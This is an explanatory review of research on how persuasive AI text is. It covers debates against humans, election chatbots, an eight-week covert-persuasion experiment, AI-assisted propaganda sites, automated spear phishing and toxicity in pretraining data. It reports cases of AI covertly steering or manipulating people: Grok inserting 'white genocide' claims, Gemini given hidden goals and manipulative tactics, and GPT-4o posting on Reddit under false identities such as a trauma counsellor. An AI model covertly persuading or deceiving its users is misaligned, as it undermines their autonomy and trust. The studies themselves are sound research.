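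| Human persuaders | Shift in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on its average across three experiments. In the experiment where the debaters first took part, it led by 6.0 points. The most persuasive person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, about four below AI's, and no more people appeared to beat AI than would be expected by chance. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

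The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up by giving 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

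### Slowing the model down

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the models to human length and speed, averaging 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. The difference in persuasiveness between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

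The limit reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. On 100-point scales, participants' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and the slowed models seemed more human to them.

This result is evidence against a large effect of polish. The models could still write well-formed sentences under the limit, while the debaters had to type their messages live, with copying and pasting disabled. If polished prose were a big advantage, the slowed models should have kept some of their lead. Better prose may still have helped them, and the debaters may have made up for it with better judgement about what to argue.

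Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

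### Do the claims cause the persuasion?

The R² of 0.89 comes from only 13 averages, and the groups differed in many ways besides their claims, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. The R² for the human groups alone was also 0.89, but there were only four of them, and a straight line often fits four points well by chance. The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is also weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because persuaders who make more claims usually make a greater number of accurate ones too.

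The experiment with slowed models is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to models. It shows that something about long, fast replies persuades people. But the researchers changed length and speed together, and longer replies have room for examples and explanations as well as extra claims. People may also lose interest when they wait a minute and a half for a reply. The researchers found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the effect.

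The debaters' tie with the slowed models is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, so the debaters must have gone from roughly three claims to between four and five. The slowed models made about 12 and did no better. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their facts better or relied more on arguments that contain no checkable facts.

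In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) separated the effect of facts from that of length. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by an average of 10.9 points out of 100, but by only 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Under those instructions, the model told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and it was still free to write fluently. This is probably the clearest evidence that fluent text is much less persuasive without facts. When they told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the original instructions.

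Costello and colleagues also asked for replies as short as possible. This halved the length of the model's side of the conversation and cut its claims by a third, from 26.2 to 17.7, but belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer replies. This result doesn't rule out that more claims persuade better, because the study could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, and the expected loss was smaller. In the debating study, persuasion followed the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling went with about the same gain. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced AI's persuasive effect there by 4.2 points. On the same curve, going from 26.2 to 17.7 would reduce it by only about 1.5.

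The two studies are compatible if persuasion depends on having enough relevant facts, and each additional fact helps less than the last. Someone who believes in a particular conspiracy has particular reasons for it, and one good answer to those reasons may persuade them more than ten other facts. A long reply is more likely to contain that answer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility and two others, that each claim may add a little or that people may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between the three.

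All three explanations depend on fairly ordinary fluency. A model has to understand an objection and write several coherent paragraphs in reply almost immediately, and an incoherent list of facts would probably persuade nobody. There is little sign that further polish helps. In the debating study, AI used fewer emphatic words such as "absolutely" than people did, and its use of emphasis and hedging didn't explain its lead.

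Models may also be making more claims without anyone asking them to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with the persuasion prompt and some of the issues from Hackenburg's 2025 study. The newer model made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier study, though the comparison wasn't controlled. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found that five models nearly always used persuasive techniques in everyday conversations, even when nobody had told them to persuade. The models relied heavily on logic and numbers, and their mix of techniques differed from that in people's Reddit replies on the same topics.

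*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade makes it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues found no clear reduction in persuasion when they gave people a similar warning, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

### Donations and lasting effects

Participants give up nothing when they change a rating on a screen, so Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment with real money. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else. Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people donated after talking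 to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

This extends AI's advantage to behaviour, though the behaviour involved only a very small sacrifice. The conversations also took place in text, and canvassers may do better when they can use their voice and face. The experiment provides little evidence about claim density, because the prompt told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but the researchers didn't include a slowed model or one without facts for comparison. Participants rated AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, which may just mean that they found it convincing overall. In an earlier experiment on political action, the same group found that information-heavy conversations worked less well than other approaches. Facts about the effect of a donation may therefore work for a different reason from facts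 about a policy.

The effects on people's views faded considerably. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the researchers contacted participants in the 2026 study again in September, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 people re-rated the political proposals. In those conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

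A shift of 1.9 points after a single chat of about 14 minutes is small, but it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because few people would remember after so long which answer the researchers wanted. But the follow-up wasn't part of the original plan, and the true effect could be as low as 0.4 points. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

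### Studies with different results

Other research has found no general advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI with people, from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference. Results varied widely between the studies, so some real differences are lost in the average.

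Their search ended in May 2025, before either of Hackenburg's studies came out. Several of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most used single messages rather than conversations. The format alone doesn't explain the result, since AI did only about 0.05 standard deviations better in conversations, a difference well within what chance could produce. When Hölbling and colleagues also allowed for the model and the subject, the advantage of conversation grew to 0.49, but they were estimating the effects of five factors from 12 results, so that figure could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis is good evidence that AI doesn't automatically persuade better than people, but much weaker evidence about recent models given a prompt that researchers chose because it had worked best before.

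An experiment on training also found mixed results for written messages. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that rarely refuses requests. They trained it on conspiracy websites, which removed its remaining refusals, and then on persuasive arguments. In the final stage, preference optimisation, they trained it on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. 835 Americans then read texts on ten political issues from the model at one of these three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

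Training on persuasive arguments made the model's texts change readers' views by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-trained model's texts did. If one reader of each model were picked at random, the first model's reader would change more about 58% of the time. The final stage added almost nothing, perhaps because its pairs came from the same collection of arguments.

These results appear to conflict with the 2025 study, in which imitating persuasive conversations didn't help but a reward model did. But a model just trained on conspiracy websites may have argued so badly that any good examples would improve it, whereas the models in the 2025 study could already hold a sensible conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't test persuasive training without the conspiracy stage, so they can't say how much it would help an ordinary model. They also found that GPT-4's texts, though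 tailored to each reader, had no more effect than neutral ones. This is surprising because even GPT-3's articles were persuasive in earlier research, and it raises some doubt about how well the texts or the measure worked. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

Google DeepMind has looked for manipulation in particular. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. Some read a set of cards that favoured one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting that side. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it not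 to deceive anyone. The table gives the approximate share of people who switched sides among those who had started out on the opposite one:

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In conversations about public policy, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to and in 8.8 per cent otherwise, according to a language model that read the conversations. It was about equally persuasive with and without the instruction. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less successful, while those in which Gemini disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people and institutions were more successful. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

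The policy results fit the idea that information persuades people more than emotional pressure does, but the health results fit it less well. On health, the version of Gemini that Akbulut and colleagues told to manipulate people changed significantly more minds than the other version, which did no better than the cards. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, which is consistent with the idea that it may have run short of things to say. The cards were also more persuasive on health, and so harder to beat, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users. The researchers didn't report how many factual claims Gemini made, so their results can't show whether a lack of new information explains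 the health results.

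## Does persuasive machine text cause harm outside the laboratory?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a text or talk to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, a persuasive text causes harm only if someone with a harmful purpose gets it in front of people who pay attention to it. Its effect must also last long enough to change what those people do, such as how they vote or where they send money.

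A chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it, and only some of them change their minds. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advertisement on Meta's social networks that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people it reached, 73 wrote two or more messages. In the researchers' experiment, a conversation about immigration raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. If the 73 conversations worked equally well, the advertisement would have changed the minds of about four people.

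### Chatbots in three election campaigns

The best-known test with real candidates appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had about 6,000 people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, keep to the facts and tailor its arguments to each person's political preferences.

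*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved further. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of an average political advertisement. In Canada and Poland, opponents moved by about 10 points. The effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, where the chatbot discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. American voters may have been harder to move on Harris and Trump because they already knew so much about both candidates.

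Points on this scale do not correspond to percentage points of the vote, because someone who moves from 85 to 81 in favour of Trump will still vote for him. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and no rival campaign answered its arguments.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told both to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest this is because the models' knowledge is uneven. A campaign could spread falsehoods with such a chatbot without intending to.

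A change of opinion can also lead to action. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg's group recruited 14,779 British adults and had recent models urge them to support a cause, for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did. But these were small actions that people could take immediately, whereas a vote may come weeks after the conversation.

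### The cost of a persuaded voter

Simon's estimate of what AI persuasion costs comes from Chen and colleagues. They first compared chatbots with videos in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive on immigration, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers then estimated what it would cost to reach people by each route:

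| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The result depends almost entirely on the third column. Both methods had a lasting effect of about 5 points in the experiment. Chen and colleagues cut the effect of advertisements to 1 per cent of that, because people at home watch them less attentively than paid participants do, but made no such cut for chatbots. The 1 per cent was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median estimate was 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, advertisements cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots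 also keep only 14 per cent of their effect outside the experiment, they cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

People who choose to talk to a chatbot may be more attentive than people waiting for a video to start, so applying the same reduction to both could underestimate chatbots. But the published figures rest on the assumptions most favourable to AI, and even then AI reduces the cost by only about half, so they are weak evidence that it has made political persuasion cheaper.

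Three of the same researchers have since found a larger effect for newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which had 19,145 participants, chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Greater persuasiveness lowers the cost of persuading each voter, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to start a conversation with a chatbot.

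Reaching enough people would also be hard. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, if people kept responding at the same rate. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and gain about 21,000 votes, even on the lowest estimate of their effect.

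### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

The Meta test measures how hard it is to recruit people through advertising, though commentators sometimes treat it as a measure of willingness to talk politics with AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you", states that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing. But most people scroll past any advertisement, including ones for things they like, and many of those who ignored this one may already have been asking a chatbot about politics.

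The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and estimated that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, an American poll by Caucus AI before the midterm elections, 60 per cent of Democrats, 54 per cent of Republicans and 68 per cent of independents said they were very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates. Only 9 per cent of undecided voters, the group a persuader would most like to reach, thought they were likely to, compared with 15 per cent of those voting Democratic and 17 per cent of those voting Republican.

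Even people who use chatbots heavily seldom bring up elections. Anthropic examined 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from the last week of September 2026, less than six weeks before the midterms. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent (roughly 25 conversations) asked for a voting recommendation. A wider category that also included public policy and social issues made up 5.75 per cent.

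People also dislike the idea of a campaign sending a chatbot to talk to them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of campaign outreach on an issue they cared about. Respondents found the outreach less acceptable, and more damaging to their trust in the organisation behind it, if the description mentioned a chatbot instead of a human campaigner. They reacted the same way to outreach meant to persuade rather than inform them. The researchers report no such penalty from AI on people's willingness to take part, so a campaign that uses chatbots might lose goodwill even if people still agree to talk to them.

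### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot can try to persuade its users without advertisements, because they already talk to the chatbot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Those claims were too blatant to go unnoticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler attempt would change people's political views.

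Researchers built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

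Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If one person were picked at random from the covert group and one from the comparison group, the first would lean further towards the chatbot's side about 51 times in 100. For the open conversation, the figure is about 60. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Covert persuasion shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

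The covert effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app, which raised the share to 60 per cent. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations.

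The messages also had little effect on the people who did see them. Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations among those who received at least one argument. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The small effect fits the earlier evidence that a chatbot needs room for many relevant facts to persuade people.

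Fading probably explains some of the gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, still less than a third of 0.36. That comparison isn't fully reliable, because people's behaviour determined who was in this subgroup.

The instruction could change views when the conversation was on the relevant subject. In an earlier week, Velez and colleagues had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they told to present social media favourably to half of them. Views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

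Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send fewer messages, but that shows little because the researchers were paying them to use it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased, so a company that tried harder to persuade users might lose some of the effect.

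This is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, but a determined company could have a larger effect by training a model to persuade, or by slanting many answers in one political direction instead of arguing about a single policy. However, few people have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

### Propaganda that already uses AI

Some people want to use machine text to mislead. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from other sites, such as the state broadcaster RT, almost word for word. Then its operators began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a slant. Some of the instructions appeared in the published text by mistake, including a note that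 one article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from before and after the site adopted AI. The site had slowed down in the two months before the change, so they compared its later output with an earlier, busier period. It still published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, because the operators could now rewrite mainstream reports and translate Russian ones.

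The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Articles from each period made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators therefore got more text that was about as persuasive as before, which agrees with the earlier experiment on GPT-3's propaganda articles.

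It is much harder to say whether the extra articles did any harm. Wack and colleagues had no figures for how many people read them, and publishing 2.4 times as many articles may not have brought the site any more readers. DC Weekly's greatest known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The operation had carefully crafted about a dozen such stories, and the rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. If so, AI contributed to the harm indirectly, by making the site cheaper to fill.

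AI companies and security firms have reported many other cases. OpenAI disrupted four operations with links to China that had used ChatGPT between March and June 2025, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). One generated comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party, then an article claiming the game had met a widespread backlash. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that posted subtly different versions of the same messages in support of figures and policies of the second Trump administration.

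Many of these efforts were clumsy. The analytics company Graphika found that all nine influence operations it examined, including some it linked to China and Russia, had increasingly adopted AI but often used it badly (NBC News, *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'*, 2025). In 2026 a largely AI-written news site with ties to a public relations firm embarrassed the organisations it was meant to promote (Plagiarism Today, *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, 2026). These reports are good evidence that people intend to influence others with AI text, but poor evidence of how much effect it has. They also cover only the operations that somebody caught, which are probably the less skilful ones.

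Researchers in Zurich covertly measured persuasion outside the laboratory by having GPT-4o post under several accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts appear to have changed more minds than 98 per cent of the forum's users. The model also wrote under false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor, which may have mattered more than its prose or its arguments. The forum's members had come to argue, so the researchers didn't have to find people willing to listen.

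### Small effects and large audiences

The evidence from ordinary use supports Simon's view that attention is the main obstacle. In a broader assessment published by the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, Linch defines persuasion to include building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people, as well as winning arguments. Experiments test only a small part of this, so he trusts them less than the lack of visible effects. He accepts that experiments may understate what models can do, because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting models lie freely, as they did on Reddit. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can already use these models, so a powerful effect should be visible by now.

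The usual reply is that small effects add up. 虎嗅网 argues that if people come to use AI for searches, shopping and political information, whoever controls it will have great power even if each conversation changes very little. If 20 million voters used one company's chatbot and the company changed how 1 per cent of them voted, it would shift 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The company would pay almost nothing to reach these voters, so the cost calculation for campaigns wouldn't apply.

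This reply is right about the number of people, but there is little evidence so far that effects grow with the number of conversations. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect did not clearly increase from week to week, and people who received more arguments weren't more persuaded. Most participants received only a few arguments in eight weeks, so a cumulative effect from daily ones is still possible. But daily arguments would be easier to notice. Anything a chatbot does to persuade its users has to appear in its answers, and outsiders could detect a change by regularly asking it the same questions.

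### Fraud

Fraud can be profitable even when almost everyone ignores it. If one message in 10,000 succeeds and costs the victim $1,000, a criminal who sends a million messages takes $100,000 from 100 people. At the same success rate, a political campaign would gain only 100 votes, too few to justify the effort.

The other steps are easier for a criminal too. The effect of persuasion fades within months, which is a problem for a campaign that needs an opinion to last until election day, but a fraud victim only has to believe a lie until the payment goes through. Rival campaigns also answer each other's arguments, while nobody sends a fraud victim the case for the other side. Because email is almost free to deliver, writing and answering messages is probably a larger share of a criminal's costs than of an advertiser's, and language models reduce that cost.

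In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups and measured how many clicked a link in simulated phishing emails. The click rate was 12 per cent for generic phishing emails, 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for emails by AI alone and 56 per cent for emails by AI with some human help.

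With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for AI and the experts could differ by more than 20 points, but the gap between either of them and the generic emails is too large to be chance. The AI emails were personalised as well as fluent, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fluency contributed. It also measured clicks rather than losses, and many people who click would stop before giving away a password or money. As with DC Weekly, AI roughly matched skilled people at a much lower cost, which may be enough to make it useful to criminals.

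### The data that would settle the matter

Researchers need to know how much money victims lose to fraud and how much of that loss comes from machine-written messages. Banks and the police have records of losses, email providers know who received the messages, and AI companies can sometimes tell which accounts generated them. Researchers could combine these records to compare losses per message for human and machine text. A rise in total fraud wouldn't be enough to show that machine text caused harm, because fraud can increase for many other reasons.

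Readership data would be the most useful addition to the evidence on propaganda. With visitor counts from before and after a site like DC Weekly adopted AI, researchers could see whether more articles brought more readers.

Elections are the hardest case to study, because the effects may be too small to observe. If a campaign offered a chatbot to randomly chosen voters, 1 per cent of them accepted, and each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the offer would shift the vote by 0.05 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this in a close two-candidate race, researchers would need to know the votes of nearly 16 million people who received the offer and as many who didn't. The absence of visible effects that Tadepalli describes is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of AI on elections, but it is almost no evidence against one of this size.

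If a chatbot's owner steered every user and moved the vote by one percentage point, a study would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect the effect. That is about 25 times as many as Velez and colleagues had in their whole experiment, but an AI company could easily run such a study on its own users. Regular outside checks of chatbots' answers would cost less and would show whether any company was trying to steer users.

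## Can a model learn to write well without learning to write harmful text?

Post-training and steering both change a model that has already learned to write harmful text. Developers could instead remove such text from the pretraining data. In recent experiments, this worked well against dangerous technical knowledge but sometimes backfired against abuse.

### Why a model matches the toxicity of its training text

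Cao and Vempala's theorem about next-token prediction has a consequence for toxic text that they don't draw themselves. A toxicity classifier reads a short passage and either flags it or doesn't, so a small enough classifier is one of the tests that the theorem covers. If a model passes this test, toxic text can't be much more or less common in its output than in its training corpus. Suppose the classifier flags 2 per cent of the 20-token passages in the corpus, and its advantage (the difference between its flagging rates for the model's text and the corpus) is at most 0.01. It will then flag between 1 and 3 per cent of the passages the model writes after openings from the corpus.

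A model can produce toxic text at a lower rate than its training corpus and still be just as fluent. Suppose 2 per cent of the passages in the corpus are toxic, and a model matches the corpus perfectly except that only 1 per cent of its passages are toxic. Its loss would be 0.0002 nats per token above the minimum, which raises perplexity by 0.02 per cent, too little for a reader to notice. Pretraining still pushes a model towards the corpus's rate, so the most direct remedy is to train on a cleaner corpus.

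Because the guarantee is only an average, a user who chooses abusive openings can get toxic text far more often than the corpus's rate.

### GPT-2 and its training text

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from 25,000 sentences in each of four ranges of toxicity. They split each sentence in half and had models continue the first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. A small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88 per cent of the toxic openings and 48 per cent of the non-toxic ones.

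If all the harmless openings carried the same risk, the second figure would mean that about 2.6 per cent of individual continuations were toxic, because 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. The harmless openings weren't typical of the web. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the openings were, so at least a third of the harmless openings must have come from toxic sentences. With no opening, GPT-2 wrote something toxic in 33 per cent of sets of 25, which corresponds to about 1.6 per cent of single attempts.

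GPT-2 learned from about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI left out links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive forums, but Perspective still scored 4.3 per cent of the documents as toxic. Gehman and colleagues traced part of the collection by matching it with a public imitation. They found that users had shared at least 63,000 of the documents on forums that Reddit has since banned or restricted, including about 4,000 on one called WhiteRights. At least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for reliability, so the collection probably also contained many falsehoods. The earlier GPT-1 learned from about 7,000 books, which also contained a lot of toxic text, and it wrote something toxic for 60 per cent of the harmless openings.

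Gehman and colleagues tested whether the training text was responsible by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, the least toxic 2 per cent of a public imitation of its original training text. The share of harmless openings that led to something toxic fell from 48 to 23 per cent. Training on the most toxic 2 per cent instead raised it to 77 per cent.

Further training on clean documents raised GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary web text from 18.04 to 18.57. Training on toxic documents raised it almost as much, to 18.53, so the small loss of quality probably came from further training on a narrow collection and not from the absence of toxic text. The reduction in toxicity may be somewhat overstated, because Perspective both selected the documents and scored the results.

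GPT-2 had already been pretrained on the original corpus, and the remaining 23 per cent suggests that this training still affected its output. Removing the abusive text before pretraining should work better.

### When some abuse in the corpus helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on some 20 billion tokens of C4, the dataset whose word filter Bender and colleagues had criticised. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from zero to 25 per cent of the total.

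Without steering or post-training, models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. But after Li and colleagues applied either method, the model whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan text became less toxic than the one trained on none. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, one of which, ToxiGen, consists of statements about minorities and disabled people. The last column gives the next-token loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

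| Training text | Later change | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
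| 10% 4chan | Preference optimisation | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength would be misleading, because strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23. It is fairer to compare versions that are about equally toxic. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and the clean model's perplexity was 26 per cent higher. On RealToxicityPrompts, steering gave the 4chan model almost no advantage, because with medium steering its score and loss were similar to those of the clean model with strong steering. Preference optimisation gave the clearest result on that test, with the 4chan model scoring 13.0 and the clean model 29.7 at almost the same loss.

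Li and colleagues explain this by the way a model represents ideas. Each idea corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's activations. There are more ideas than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of idea *i* as

Eᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length one. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the direction for some other idea, and the prose may suffer. With an entanglement of 0.1, the side effect is much smaller.

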